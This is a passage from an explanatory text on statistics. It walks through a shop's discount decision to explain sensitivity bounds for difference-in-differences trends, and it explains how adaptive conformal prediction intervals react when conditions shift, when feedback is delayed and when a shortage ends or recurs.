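| Difference | +0.5 | −1 | +9 |

The estimated effect is 9. Trends were not quite parallel before the discount, however, and the largest monthly departure was 1. Rambachan and Roth assume that

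each later monthly departure ≤ M × largest earlier monthly departure

in absolute size. The effect in month 4 is then within M of 9, so the conclusion that the discount pays fails at M = 2. Departures can add up, so if the estimate were still 9 in month 5, the interval would be 9 ± 2M and the conclusion would fail at M = 1. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the treatment as after it. Their confidence intervals also allow for chance error in the measured departures. For departures that build up smoothly, they offer a different limit, on how quickly the trend can bend.

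If the limit holds, the interval contains the true effect. But the limit comes from past disturbances, so it may be far too small when a new hidden cause appears. The shop could have applied the same arithmetic to its original forecast, using weekly changes in the effect instead of departures from parallel trends. The effect had stayed at 4 through week 10, so the largest past change was zero. The forecast interval for week 11 would have been exactly 4 for any value of M, but the effect rose to 10.

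After week 11, the largest past change is 6. The interval for week 12 is 10 ± 6M, which reaches the break-even point at M = 0.5. The interval for week 14 is 10 ± 18M, which reaches it at M = 1/6. Even a small M is now enough to cast doubt on the discount, whereas no value of M was large enough before the jump.

*Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) identifies a related problem in difference-in-differences studies. Suppose that in month 4 sales fell by 5 in the south and rose by 4 in the north. The estimated effect is still 9, and the largest earlier departure is still 1, so the interval is unchanged. But something new has clearly happened in the south. If it also happened in the north, the discount added 9. If it happened only in the south, northern sales would probably have risen by 0 or 1 without the discount, as in earlier months, so the discount added only 3 or 4 and loses money. The shop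 can't determine which is true from these sales, however much data it has on them.

Leavitt therefore replaces the largest earlier departure with the largest gap between the south's latest change and any earlier change in either region. In the original table that gap is 1, so the two methods agree. After the fall in the south, the gap is 6, so the interval becomes 9 ± 6M and the conclusion fails at M = 1/3. Leavitt's method doesn't help if the new cause affects only the north. If a rival in the north sold out just as the discount began, the estimate would rise but neither method's interval would widen.

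Past departures can also mislead if people react to a treatment in advance. Northern customers who hear about the discount might put off buying, which would lower sales before it starts. Fenaroli (2026) derives bounds that allow for both anticipation and violations of parallel trends (*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*).

### Intervals that widen after a miss

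Limits such as δ and M stay fixed once the shop sets them, but adaptive conformal inference adjusts the width of a forecast interval as results arrive. It builds on conformal prediction, which makes a 90% interval just wide enough to have contained about 90% of past errors. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is false when a shortage ends.

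Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate α_t, so that the interval is wide enough for a share 1 − α_t of past errors. After each result they update it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

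The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T periods:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses)

which rearranges to

share of misses − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The working rate can't wander far. Once it falls below 0 the interval includes every possible value, so the next result is a success and the rate rises. Once it exceeds 1 the interval is empty, so the next result is a miss and the rate falls. Since each step is smaller than γ, the rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and therefore

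|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

This limit holds for any data, including data from a rival trying to make the forecasts fail. It requires only that the shop sees every outcome before its next update. With the values above and a starting rate of 0.1, the limit is 181/T, so after 1,000 weeks (about 19 years) the share of misses is guaranteed to be within about 18 percentage points of the target.

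This guarantee, like the one for mixing memory with recent data, limits a total, so the misses can come all at once. A shop with 20 misses in 200 weeks has 90% coverage even if all 20 came in a row after the rival restocked.

Suppose the shop keeps forecasting 10 after the effect has dropped to 4, and its past errors and current noise both have a standard deviation of 2. At first, the 90% interval runs from 6.7 to 13.3 and misses about nine weeks in ten. The interval takes roughly 27 weeks, with about 22 misses, to extend down to 4, and even then it misses half the time. Revising the forecast would help much sooner, but the guarantee holds even if the shop never revises it.

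A step size of 0.05 reacts faster, but three misses in a row push the working rate from 0.1 to below zero, and for the next eight weeks the interval includes every possible effect. Those weeks count as successes, although the interval doesn't help the shop decide whether to offer the discount. Gibbs and Candès show that, when a hidden environment switches between states, the step size that minimises their error bound grows with the square root of the average change. To choose that step size, the shop would have to know how much its hidden context usually changes.

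In tests on stock-market volatility, coverage stayed near 90% for four stocks on which a fixed method had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But this coverage was an average over 500 trading days, so a run of 20 misses would lower it by less than four percentage points.

Later researchers have tried to shorten the run of misses. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explicitly aims to shorten recovery time, the number of steps until coverage returns to its target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that detects changes by adding up coverage errors, much like the cumulative-sum test. When conditions swing back and forth, errors counted from a single starting date can cancel out, so the method checks many stretches of time for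 the largest deviation.

The width of the intervals is also a problem. In simulations with an abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that adaptive conformal inference restored coverage mainly by widening every interval. A version that also adapted to the recorded inputs reached the target coverage with much narrower intervals. The shop would gain less from that version because its inputs don't show the rival's stock.

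When results arrive late, the method can miss more times in a row. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that forecasting τ steps ahead splits the method into τ separate sequences, each of which learns only from its own misses. If a sequence starts from a working rate of 0.1 and uses a step size of 0.005, it can miss at most 23 times in a row. A shop that forecasts three weeks ahead has three such sequences, so it could miss 69 weeks in a row.

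Constant adjustment also makes intervals less accurate when nothing has changed. Even perfect 90% intervals miss at random, and over 1,000 weeks the number of misses typically differs from the expected 100 by about √(0.09 × 1,000), or 9.5. A constant step size keeps the excess or shortfall within a fixed limit, however long the record. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this forces intervals away from their correct width even on stable data. A limit that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of weeks need not slow how quickly a method learns the correct width.

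Gui and colleagues achieve this by using ordinary conformal intervals until the next result could break the limit, and then making the interval include everything or nothing. With a limit of 0.5√T, a shop whose misses were on target at week 100 could miss at most five times in a row, because the sixth interval would include every possible effect. They leave open how to keep intervals informative when the data drift.

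### A shift that lasts, ends or recurs

Suppose the shop fixes its plan for weeks 12 to 21 and keeps its forecast at 10. The shortage either lasts throughout, ends after week 13, or ends after week 13 and returns in week 19. The first three rows of the table give total earnings relative to break-even. The last two are counts of weeks. The bounds use M = 1, and the adaptive intervals use a step size of 0.005 with noise of 2.

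| | Lasts | Ends | Recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for everyone | 30 | −18 | 0 |
| Discount for half (minimax regret) | 15 | −9 | 0 |
| Discount for nobody (worst case) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weeks when the effect is within the bounds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected misses by the adaptive intervals | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The bounds are right every time, but they already run from 4 to 16 in week 12, so the shop can never use them to decide whether to offer the discount. The adaptive intervals are more informative while the shortage lasts but fail in most weeks after it ends.

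When the shortage recurs, a shop that recognised each switch at once would earn 15, and none of the fixed plans earns anything. Offering the discount to half the visitors does make the switches easier to detect, though. If the shop kept only a tenth of its visitors at full price, the noise in its weekly measurement would be about two thirds larger than with an even split, and by the simple formula it would take nearly three times as long to detect that the shortage had ended.
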